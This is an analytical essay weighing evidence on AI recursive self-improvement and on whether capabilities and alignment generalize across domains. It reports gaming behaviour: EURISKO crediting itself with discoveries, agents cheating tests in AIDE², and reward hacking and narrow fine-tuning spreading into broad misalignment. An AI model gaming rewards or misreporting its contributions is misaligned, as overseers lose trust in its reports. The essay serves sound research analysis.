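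Later systems ran for longer without help. AIDE², which rewrites the code of a research agent, worked unattended for eight days and found seven successive improvements, according to *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), an introductory article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. The improved versions also did better on tasks they had not seen. The article adds that nobody has shown that these versions were better at producing the next one, as a recursive gain would require. Another Huxiu article, *递归自我改进* (2026), reports that a system called ELITE raised its score on the harder SWE-bench Pro from 60 to 85.6 percent with the same underlying model.

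These systems also need reliable tests. EURISKO once learned to list itself as a contributor to discoveries it hadn't made, which raised its standing without improving anything. AIDE² uses hidden tests to discourage such cheating, and they reduced it but didn't eliminate it. The second Huxiu article cites an analysis in which checking the candidate changes accounted for 74.8 to 93.6 percent of the cost. If checking accounts for 80 percent, an agent that proposed perfect ideas at no cost would reduce the total by only a fifth, unless it also needed fewer attempts.

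### Changes to training code and weights

A better harness can't teach a model much that it doesn't already know, so a sudden jump through self-modification would require changes to more than the harness. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is a partial example. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, each a possible solution to a problem. A language model alters some of the better ones, an evaluator scores the results, and the cycle repeats. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) notes that AlphaEvolve has worked on data-centre scheduling, circuit design and the code that multiplies matrices. Neural networks spend most of their computing time on matrix multiplication, so with faster code for it, the next model takes less computing time to train.

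AlphaEvolve therefore contributes to a loop without rewriting itself. People choose the problem, write the starting program and usually supply the evaluator, which is often the hard part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians and other experts who used AlphaEvolve, found that they spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting what it rewarded before AlphaEvolve produced valid solutions.

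Other systems work on the training process. According to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, a system called A-Evolve-Training tried different techniques for training a language model with 30 billion weights and used the results to decide what to try next. It made modest gains over four rounds. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that it was "nonsense" to expect AI to start producing better and better AIs by itself. He argued that a system would also have to improve its training and hardware and test the results exhaustively in the real world. A self-improvement loop that runs for a few years on better software would not need to do all of this, but these requirements would eventually slow it down.

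AI systems still rarely change weights directly. The Rio Times describes a second part of the November 2026 experiment in which a model edited its own weights. Researchers damaged a copy of the model by overwriting part of one of its 64 layers with random noise. According to the second Huxiu article, the model's repairs raised the copy's score on an image test from 7 to 70 percent.

The Rio Times also reports that, two weeks earlier, researchers at MIT had described how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited the weights of a much smaller model. Astra changed 0.016 percent of them, and the small model's score on a 500-problem mathematics test rose from 7.9 to 48.1 percent. Such a small edit probably brought out an ability the model already had, as prompting sometimes does, rather than teaching it mathematics. Astra's own weights stayed the same, so the edit didn't improve Astra itself.

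| System | What it changes | What people supply | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own program | The model, the tests and the rules for choosing agents | SWE-bench score from 20 to 50 percent |
| AIDE² | The program of a research agent | The goal and the tests | Seven successive improvements in eight days |
| AlphaEvolve | Code for a chosen problem | The problem, a starting program and usually the evaluator | New algorithms and mathematical constructions |
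| A-Evolve-Training | The way another model trains | The model and the goal | Modest gains over four rounds |
| The 27-billion-weight model | Its own weights | Practice problems with answers | A gain of 6.6 points that did not accumulate |

Systems that reach further down this table have weaker results as self-improvers. Huxiu's introduction mentions a test, AI4AI-Bench, in which most agents did not change the core learning algorithm. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* concludes that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce later changes, but it finds no reliable acceleration.

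### What the companies report about their own research

AI can also help build its successor by working alongside human researchers. Most of the evidence about this comes from AI companies, which benefit from looking advanced, and outsiders can rarely check their claims.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. A typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it counts lines of code and not their value. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

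Claude does best when someone else has set the goal and a computer can check the result. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks the model to make it run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so this result doesn't imply a 52-fold gain in real training.

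In another test, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured how much of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best performance each team closed. Two people closed about 23 percent of it in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 combined hours, which cost about $18,000. Humans had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

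Choosing what to do next is harder for AI systems. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off course, showed models the work up to that point and asked for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged the answers. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time, against 51 percent for the best model of November 2025. This comparison favored the models because the researcher had chosen badly each time. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

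METR (2026), a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, criticized Anthropic's earlier risk report from February. It thought the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of the survey's sample size and framing and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it.

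In September Anthropic added an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, which comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the field. It runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no person involved. At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Over 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

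iFeng's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks in its July work records, sorted into 542 categories at several levels of detail. One Claude model investigated how people and AI carried out the work, and another assigned the levels. Anthropic was therefore using its own models to grade its own models, though a consistent bias would affect the level of the index more than its rise.

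In the same month, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning accounted for a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

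OpenAI researchers also ran more experiments than before, but the company's supply of computing power had grown too, so AI can't account for all of the increase. OpenAI's separate "RSI Index" measures how well a model can help with AI research. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9 percent on it, and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, scored 41.7 percent. Huxiu warns against treating the index as a measure of how close recursive self-improvement is, because OpenAI has not published the full set of tasks or their weights.

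Later claims from the companies are stronger. According to therandomarchivist's personal blog, in *2027*, OpenAI gave a newer Astra model its "High" rating for self-improvement in November, and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". Neither claim includes an estimate of how much faster research had become.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

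When AI writes most of a company's code, the company's research speeds up, but the rest of the work limits the gain. Suppose that writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it eight times as fast. The project then takes 56 percent as long as before, which makes it only 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when such gains would keep the acceleration going without any growth in human labour or computing power. Their model follows a loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds further improvements in algorithms. The strength of the loop is the product of three numbers:

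loop strength = return to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained from better algorithms.

Above 1, the loop sustains its own acceleration. Below 1, each round of gains is smaller than the last.

They estimate the return to research from past growth. The efficiency of algorithms has roughly tripled each year, and so has the effort that goes into research, which gives a return of 1. For capability they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They estimate the last term at 6.5, which means that tripling the efficiency of algorithms raises the index by about seven points (6.5 × ln 3). Given these two values, the middle term must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each point on the index would have to make research about 15 percent more productive.

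They then roughly estimate how much each point now adds to engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear gain in engineers' productivity. If engineers now work four times as fast, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point has added about 9 percent, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

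A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a great deal. At 9 percent, its strength is 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.59. If outside inputs such as staff and computing power keep growing steadily, algorithms in the model eventually improve 1/(1 − 0.59) ≈ 2.4 times as fast as they would without the loop. At 12 percent the multiple is about 4.5, and it rises without limit as the strength approaches 1. Progress would therefore seem to accelerate strongly as the loop neared the threshold, with no visible break on the day it crossed.

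The conclusion also depends on which estimate of past progress goes into the formula, and Cunningham and colleagues cite several. In the table, research effort always grows threefold a year, and only the growth in efficiency varies.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Gain needed per index point | Is 9 percent enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18 percent | No |
| 3-fold | 15 percent | No |
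| 3.5-fold | 13 percent | No |
| 10-fold | 7 percent | Yes |

The tenfold estimate, from an Epoch AI researcher, covers the whole process of building a model, not just the first stage of training, and would already put the loop above the threshold. But the fourfold productivity gain behind the 9 percent is probably too high, and research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold. OpenAI said that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If effort grew ninefold a year while efficiency tripled, the gain needed would double to about 31 percent. The calculation is useful for showing what to measure, but its conclusion that the loop has not yet passed the threshold is far from certain.

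Cunningham and colleagues also explain how a loop could start and then stall. Suppose that training a model requires two processes, each using one unit of computing power, and AI reduces only one of them to a hundredth of a unit. The total falls from 2 to 1.01, so training becomes about twice as efficient and then stops improving, which they call a "growth spurt". They think AI will help most where checking a result takes little computing power, as in making code run faster, and less with new network designs, which developers must train before they can judge them. Experiments are a likely bottleneck because they use so much computing power, about 90 percent of what OpenAI used for research and development in 2024.

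For the same reason, they expect a narrow acceleration before a broad one. AI could become much better at mathematics, software and optimizing algorithms while improving slowly at work that is harder to check. They allow that a narrow system might discover a way of learning that works everywhere. That would combine the two accounts of the jump, but self-improvement would lead to generality, the reverse of the order Soares suggested.

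### A slope so far

The self-modification account requires access, understanding, skill at AI research and sufficient returns. Systems now routinely have access to their programs, and in a few experiments to their weights. They are skilled at writing and speeding up AI code, often more so than humans, but weaker at deciding which research is worth doing. The returns are uncertain.

Understanding is the least developed of the four. The model that edited its own weights tried changes and checked them against an answer key, which is closer to careful trial and error than to the insight that Yudkowsky expected to set off the main break. A loop may not need that insight, however. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that improvement can run through a research system of agents, people, automatic tests and computers, without any one AI rewriting itself. That is a good description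 of what Anthropic and OpenAI report.

In Anthropic's index, the share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months. AI's role grew quickly, but the index can't show whether the underlying ability jumped, because a task counts only once it passes from AL3 to AL4. If many tasks were just below that line, a small, steady improvement would move many of them across it at nearly the same time.

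The length of task that models can complete is a better guide. By Anthropic's account, in March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks that take an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take 12 hours. Task length therefore grew by a factor of about 22 in the first year and 8 in the second. A strong feedback loop would make the doubling time shorter, and these three models don't show that.

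The best outside estimate of the overall effect dates from November 2026. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that Anthropic commissioned it from METR. METR estimated that Anthropic's test scores had risen as much in the past year as they would have in two years at the earlier pace. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI's help with code, "with substantial uncertainty". On a simple reading, that help added about 0.8 years of progress. Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public, redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors.

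One extra year of progress is a small discontinuity compared with the roughly five that chess programs gained in 2007. A doubled pace fits the gradual automation that Christiano forecast, in which AI doubles the pace of research and then doubles it again some months later. It is also compatible with a loop that becomes explosive, because such a loop can stay close to the ordinary trend for its first few years. A second doubling that took less time than the first, without a matching rise in computing power, would be much stronger evidence for the self-modification account.

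## Evidence on skills that carry over to untrained domains

Soares's account is harder to check against the trend than the self-improvement account, because he puts the jump in the future and expects the systems before it to look much like today's.

### Whether the account can be tested

In a note to his 2022 post, Soares responds to the charge that his view is unfalsifiable by naming some results that wouldn't count against it. Language models answer moral questions about as well as other questions, but he considers this hardly any evidence about how difficult alignment is. He points out that chimpanzees follow human cues better than squirrels do, but would be no more likely than squirrels to give up their hunger for the sake of having more offspring if both were made clever enough to understand evolution. He expects models to keep improving on alignment tests until the turn, and their scores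 to give people a false sense of security. He also thinks most of the warning signs have already appeared.

In a June 2022 exchange with Soares, Christiano complained that, as far as he could tell, nothing would count against Soares's model until the very end. He argued that, by the rules of probability, if seeing some property in today's systems would raise your confidence in a theory, then not seeing it must lower your confidence. His example was an AI that makes plans whose consequences it can't explain. If Soares expects powerful AI to do this, then today's language models are evidence against his view, because they can mostly explain their plans, to the extent that they understand them at all. That evidence is weak only if he was already confident that early systems would not make such plans.

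Soares accepted part of this. He said he lost a little ground every day, because Christiano's model predicts each next small step more confidently than his own does. Suppose, for illustration, that Christiano gives each step a 95 percent chance and Soares gives it 80 percent. One success multiplies the odds in favor of Christiano's model by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. Ten successes multiply them by (0.95/0.80)^10, or about 5.6. This assumes the steps are independent, but a single new training method can produce several at once. Soares thought the real ratios were not very large.

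Soares did make one forecast that people can check. He doubted that language models could fully automate programming, and said he would be surprised if tools like GitHub's coding assistant Copilot improved smoothly until they could build something as complex as Twitter. In a follow-up to its September report, OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. OpenAI is assessing its own agents, and the tasks are much smaller than building Twitter. But if the rise continues, Soares's forecast will be wrong, although he could still expect a sharp left turn later or from another kind of system.

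Much of his account is testable. If the same patterns of thought work across many fields, and training finds them, then a model trained in one field should improve in others. If models acquire those patterns abruptly, the capability trend should show a break. But nobody can test the claim that the turn still lies ahead, because it gives no date and so is consistent with any number of years without a turn. Evidence can gradually weaken the account, but no single result before the turn could refute it.

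To make testing fairer, Soares suggested that people describe an experiment related to alignment and let him guess how the system had done before they told him. He found it easier to predict the result of a particular experiment than the progress of the whole field.

### Training in one field and testing in others

The most direct experiments use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that pass an automatic check. If the training teaches a general way of thinking, scores should also rise in fields it left out.

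*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) looked for such gains in two ways. It first compared 18 models whose developers had disclosed the training data with the models they started from, using 16 benchmarks in mathematics, programming and knowledge-heavy subjects such as law, medicine and finance. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the fields where the models had trained and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere. Results varied widely between models. One model trained only on mathematics gained 5.1 points there and 1.7 points in other fields. A coding model with seven billion weights gained 30 points in its own field and lost 23 outside it.

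These models differed in many ways besides their training data, so Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They made three copies of a model with 1.5 billion weights and trained each on 40,000 problems, one copy on mathematics, one on code and one on knowledge-heavy questions. Training on mathematics helped with code and training on code helped with mathematics, but neither helped with the knowledge-heavy subjects. Training on knowledge-heavy questions helped with mathematics and code but didn't carry over well from one knowledge-heavy subject to another. The pattern held when they changed the training algorithm, the length of training or the starting model.

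If the benefit of reinforcement learning depended on what the exercises taught, practice in law should help with medicine before it helped with algebra. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), however, mathematics, code and science scores rose after training in other fields, while logic, simulation and tabular tasks improved mainly when the training included them. The researchers think the model had already learned a lot about mathematics, code and science from its first stage of training on ordinary text, and that reinforcement learning brought out that knowledge even when the exercises came from another field.

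In *When Domains Interact* (2026), researchers trained a model with four billion weights on 5,000 problems from one field at a time. Training in other fields affected mathematics and science more than it affected logic and puzzles, which fits the same explanation.

Some of the apparent transfer may therefore be training eliciting abilities the model already had, which resembles a small capability overhang. If so, the gain can't go far beyond what the model has already stored.

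Training a model in one field can even make it worse in another. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on one set of mathematics problems raised a model's average puzzle score from 9.07 to 24.08 percent but made it worse at coding. It also lowered the model's score on CountDown, a dataset the researchers also class as mathematics, from 1.05 to 0.04 percent. In *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026), by contrast, small models trained only on mathematics kept or slightly improved their scores in general reasoning and coding. How a model is trained seems to matter, since Hu and colleagues found that some models trained on mathematics improved in other fields while others got worse.

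The result that best supports Soares's view comes from *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which describes a model that predicts how a computer environment will respond to an agent's actions. In one experiment, researchers trained a model only on records of terminal sessions, in which an agent types commands and reads the output, then tested its predictions in three other environments.

| Environment | Score before | Score after | Gain |
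|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal (trained) | 32.8 | 47.0 | 14.2 |
| Software engineering | 52.0 | 63.5 | 11.5 |
| Search | 20.2 | 32.0 | 11.8 |
| Calls to outside tools | 53.5 | 58.5 | 5.0 |

Typing commands in a terminal and calling an outside tool involve different syntax and produce different kinds of response, yet practice with one improved predictions about the other. The researchers conclude that the model got better at something the environments share, such as how an error in one step affects later ones. Soares's account requires this kind of shared structure. However, the gains in the other environments appeared within ten training steps, which again suggests that the model already had much of the ability. All four environments also consist of text on a computer, so they are much more alike than video games and bioengineering.

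These experiments used small models, mostly with 1.5 to 35 billion weights, so they would miss a general method that appears only in much larger ones. But the largest models have uneven skills too. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 percent of those that involved launching one, and 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve its models to users. A person who did one of these jobs well would probably not be so much worse at the others.

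### What reasoning models did to the trend

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview, the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem in text before answering, and their training relies heavily on reinforcement learning. Human researchers devised the training method and used gradient descent to carry it out, so its success did not come from self-modification. The method is the best large-scale example so far of a new training method that might have pushed AI across a generality threshold.

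Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* analyses 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which set a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. That is about 1.9 times as fast, though the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1.

The date of the break makes it harder to credit reasoning models, because the 90 percent interval runs from March 2023 to August 2024, entirely before the release of o1. The LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* raises the same problem for METR's measure of the length of task that models can complete. It puts the start of the faster trend in February or March 2024 and counts several models that don't reason in text first as part of that trend. Epoch AI, however, dates the change in METR's trend to October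 2024.

Part of the discrepancy may come from the method. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines and required them to meet at the break, so the fit could detect a change of pace but not a jump. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) dropped that requirement and tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of progress, checking how well each predicted later scores from earlier ones. On three of the measures, the best overall fit was a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models had a one-off jump, followed by progress two to three times as fast.

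In an update with data to September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that reasoning models improve by 14 points a year and other models by 6. On 12 September 2024, the day o1 was released, the two trend lines are at about 137.3 and 132.6. The gap of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the old pace, compared with about five years for the chess programs of 2007. The true gap may be smaller, because the uncertainty ranges around the two lines overlap.

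We can also work out where the lines would have met. With the unrounded rates, the faster line falls back to the slower one

4.7 / (14.2 − 6.4) ≈ 0.6 years

before o1's release, which is about February 2024. A method that forces the lines to meet would therefore place the break months too early, even if everything had changed in September. That may explain much of the early date in Epoch AI's first analysis. It doesn't explain why some models without reasoning were already on METR's faster trend.

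By September 2026, reasoning models were about 20 points above the old trend. The jump accounts for 4.7 of those points and the faster pace for the other 15 or so. Crossing a generality threshold could explain the jump but not the faster pace.

A strong self-improvement loop would have steepened the slope repeatedly, but the records set by reasoning models lie close to a straight line. This is only moderate evidence against a loop. Epoch AI notes that the scale of its index is arbitrary, so a straight line doesn't prove that ability grew at a constant rate. Several curves that keep accelerating also fit individual measures well.

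A more ordinary explanation is that reasoning gave developers something new to scale up. They could use more computing power for reinforcement learning and for letting the finished model think, which would speed up progress for as long as they kept increasing the amount. This explanation requires neither a threshold nor a loop, and it fits Christiano's view that people drive the research forward.

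The gains were also less general than the index suggests. Epoch AI's fourth measure came from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model gets five attempts and no outside tools. A single straight line fit the WeirdML data best, with no sign of a speed-up. However, the data cover only about one year before reasoning models, which is too little to rule one out. The three measures that sped up rely mostly on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and developers have concentrated their training. If a general method of thinking had arrived in 2024, progress on unfamiliar problems should have sped up too.

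The newest record may be the first sign that the trend line is bending upward. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored 174, against a previous high of 169 for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models, fitted to records up to June, gives 168 for that week, with a 90 percent range of about 164 to 174. The new model is six points above the line, or about five months ahead of the trend, and close to the top of the range.

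Such a score could come from AI beginning to speed up AI research, or from chance. Bogaart and colleagues say that AI's contributions to AI research could accelerate progress, but they call the score "just one data point". Epoch AI had also just changed how it calculates the index, which moved the scores of strong models by about one point on average.

### When conduct carries over

The experiments closest to Soares's claim about alignment study emergent misalignment, in which narrow training changes a model's behavior broadly. Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that further training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions. In late 2025 Anthropic reported a similar effect from reward hacking, or earning a reward by cheating instead of doing the task. Models that learned to cheat in the company's production training also behaved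 worse in other ways.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a clear example of transfer in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with 70 billion weights, which is larger than the models used in most of the transfer experiments. After further training on risky financial data, the model's rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7 percent, and its score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3 to 46.2 percent.

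They then tried to repair the damaged model without any more training. They had extracted a pattern associated with honesty from the original model's internal activity, and they added it to the damaged model's activity as it ran. The damaged model's honesty score rose to 79.4 percent, higher than the original model's, but its rate of misaligned answers fell only to 24.2 percent, or 20.8 percent with a variant of the method. The narrow training seems to have made honest answers less likely while leaving the model's internal representation of honesty usable.

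Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested whether different learning schedules could teach a model the narrow task without the wider damage. They found no strong case of a model that learned the task equally well and behaved better on unrelated questions. The training changed the model's internal activity in similar ways on the training prompts and on the unrelated test prompts. But the damage was uneven, and the model's activity before the narrow training helped predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards, so what it had learned earlier also shaped the result.

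These results don't fit well with part of Soares's argument. He describes goals as a free parameter with no attractor well of their own, yet in these experiments bad conduct spread from finance to unrelated subjects, apparently more widely than skill in mathematics spread to law. If bad conduct spreads because the model learns something like a character instead of a list of separate rules, good conduct might spread the same way. That would support Pope and Millidge's expectation that alignment will generalize further than capabilities.

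The same results support Soares's claim that present-day alignment is shallow. Llama-3.3-70B gave no misaligned answers on this test before its narrow training on financial data, but it did afterward. Testing it only before that training would have given the false sense of security he describes.

Neither reading tests Soares's prediction directly, because the training itself pushed the models towards bad conduct. He expects alignment to fail without such a push, simply because the system has become more capable. Anthropic's study comes closer to testing this, since developers use that kind of training to improve a model's skills and the bad conduct was a side effect, but the model had still received rewards for cheating.

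A direct test would be to raise a model's ability sharply in a new field, without rewarding bad conduct, and check whether its earlier safety training still worked there. A failure would support Soares's view only if he would also have accepted a success as evidence against it. In 2022 he said that he would learn little from good behaviour before the turn, so by Christiano's rule he should also learn little from bad behaviour in the same models.
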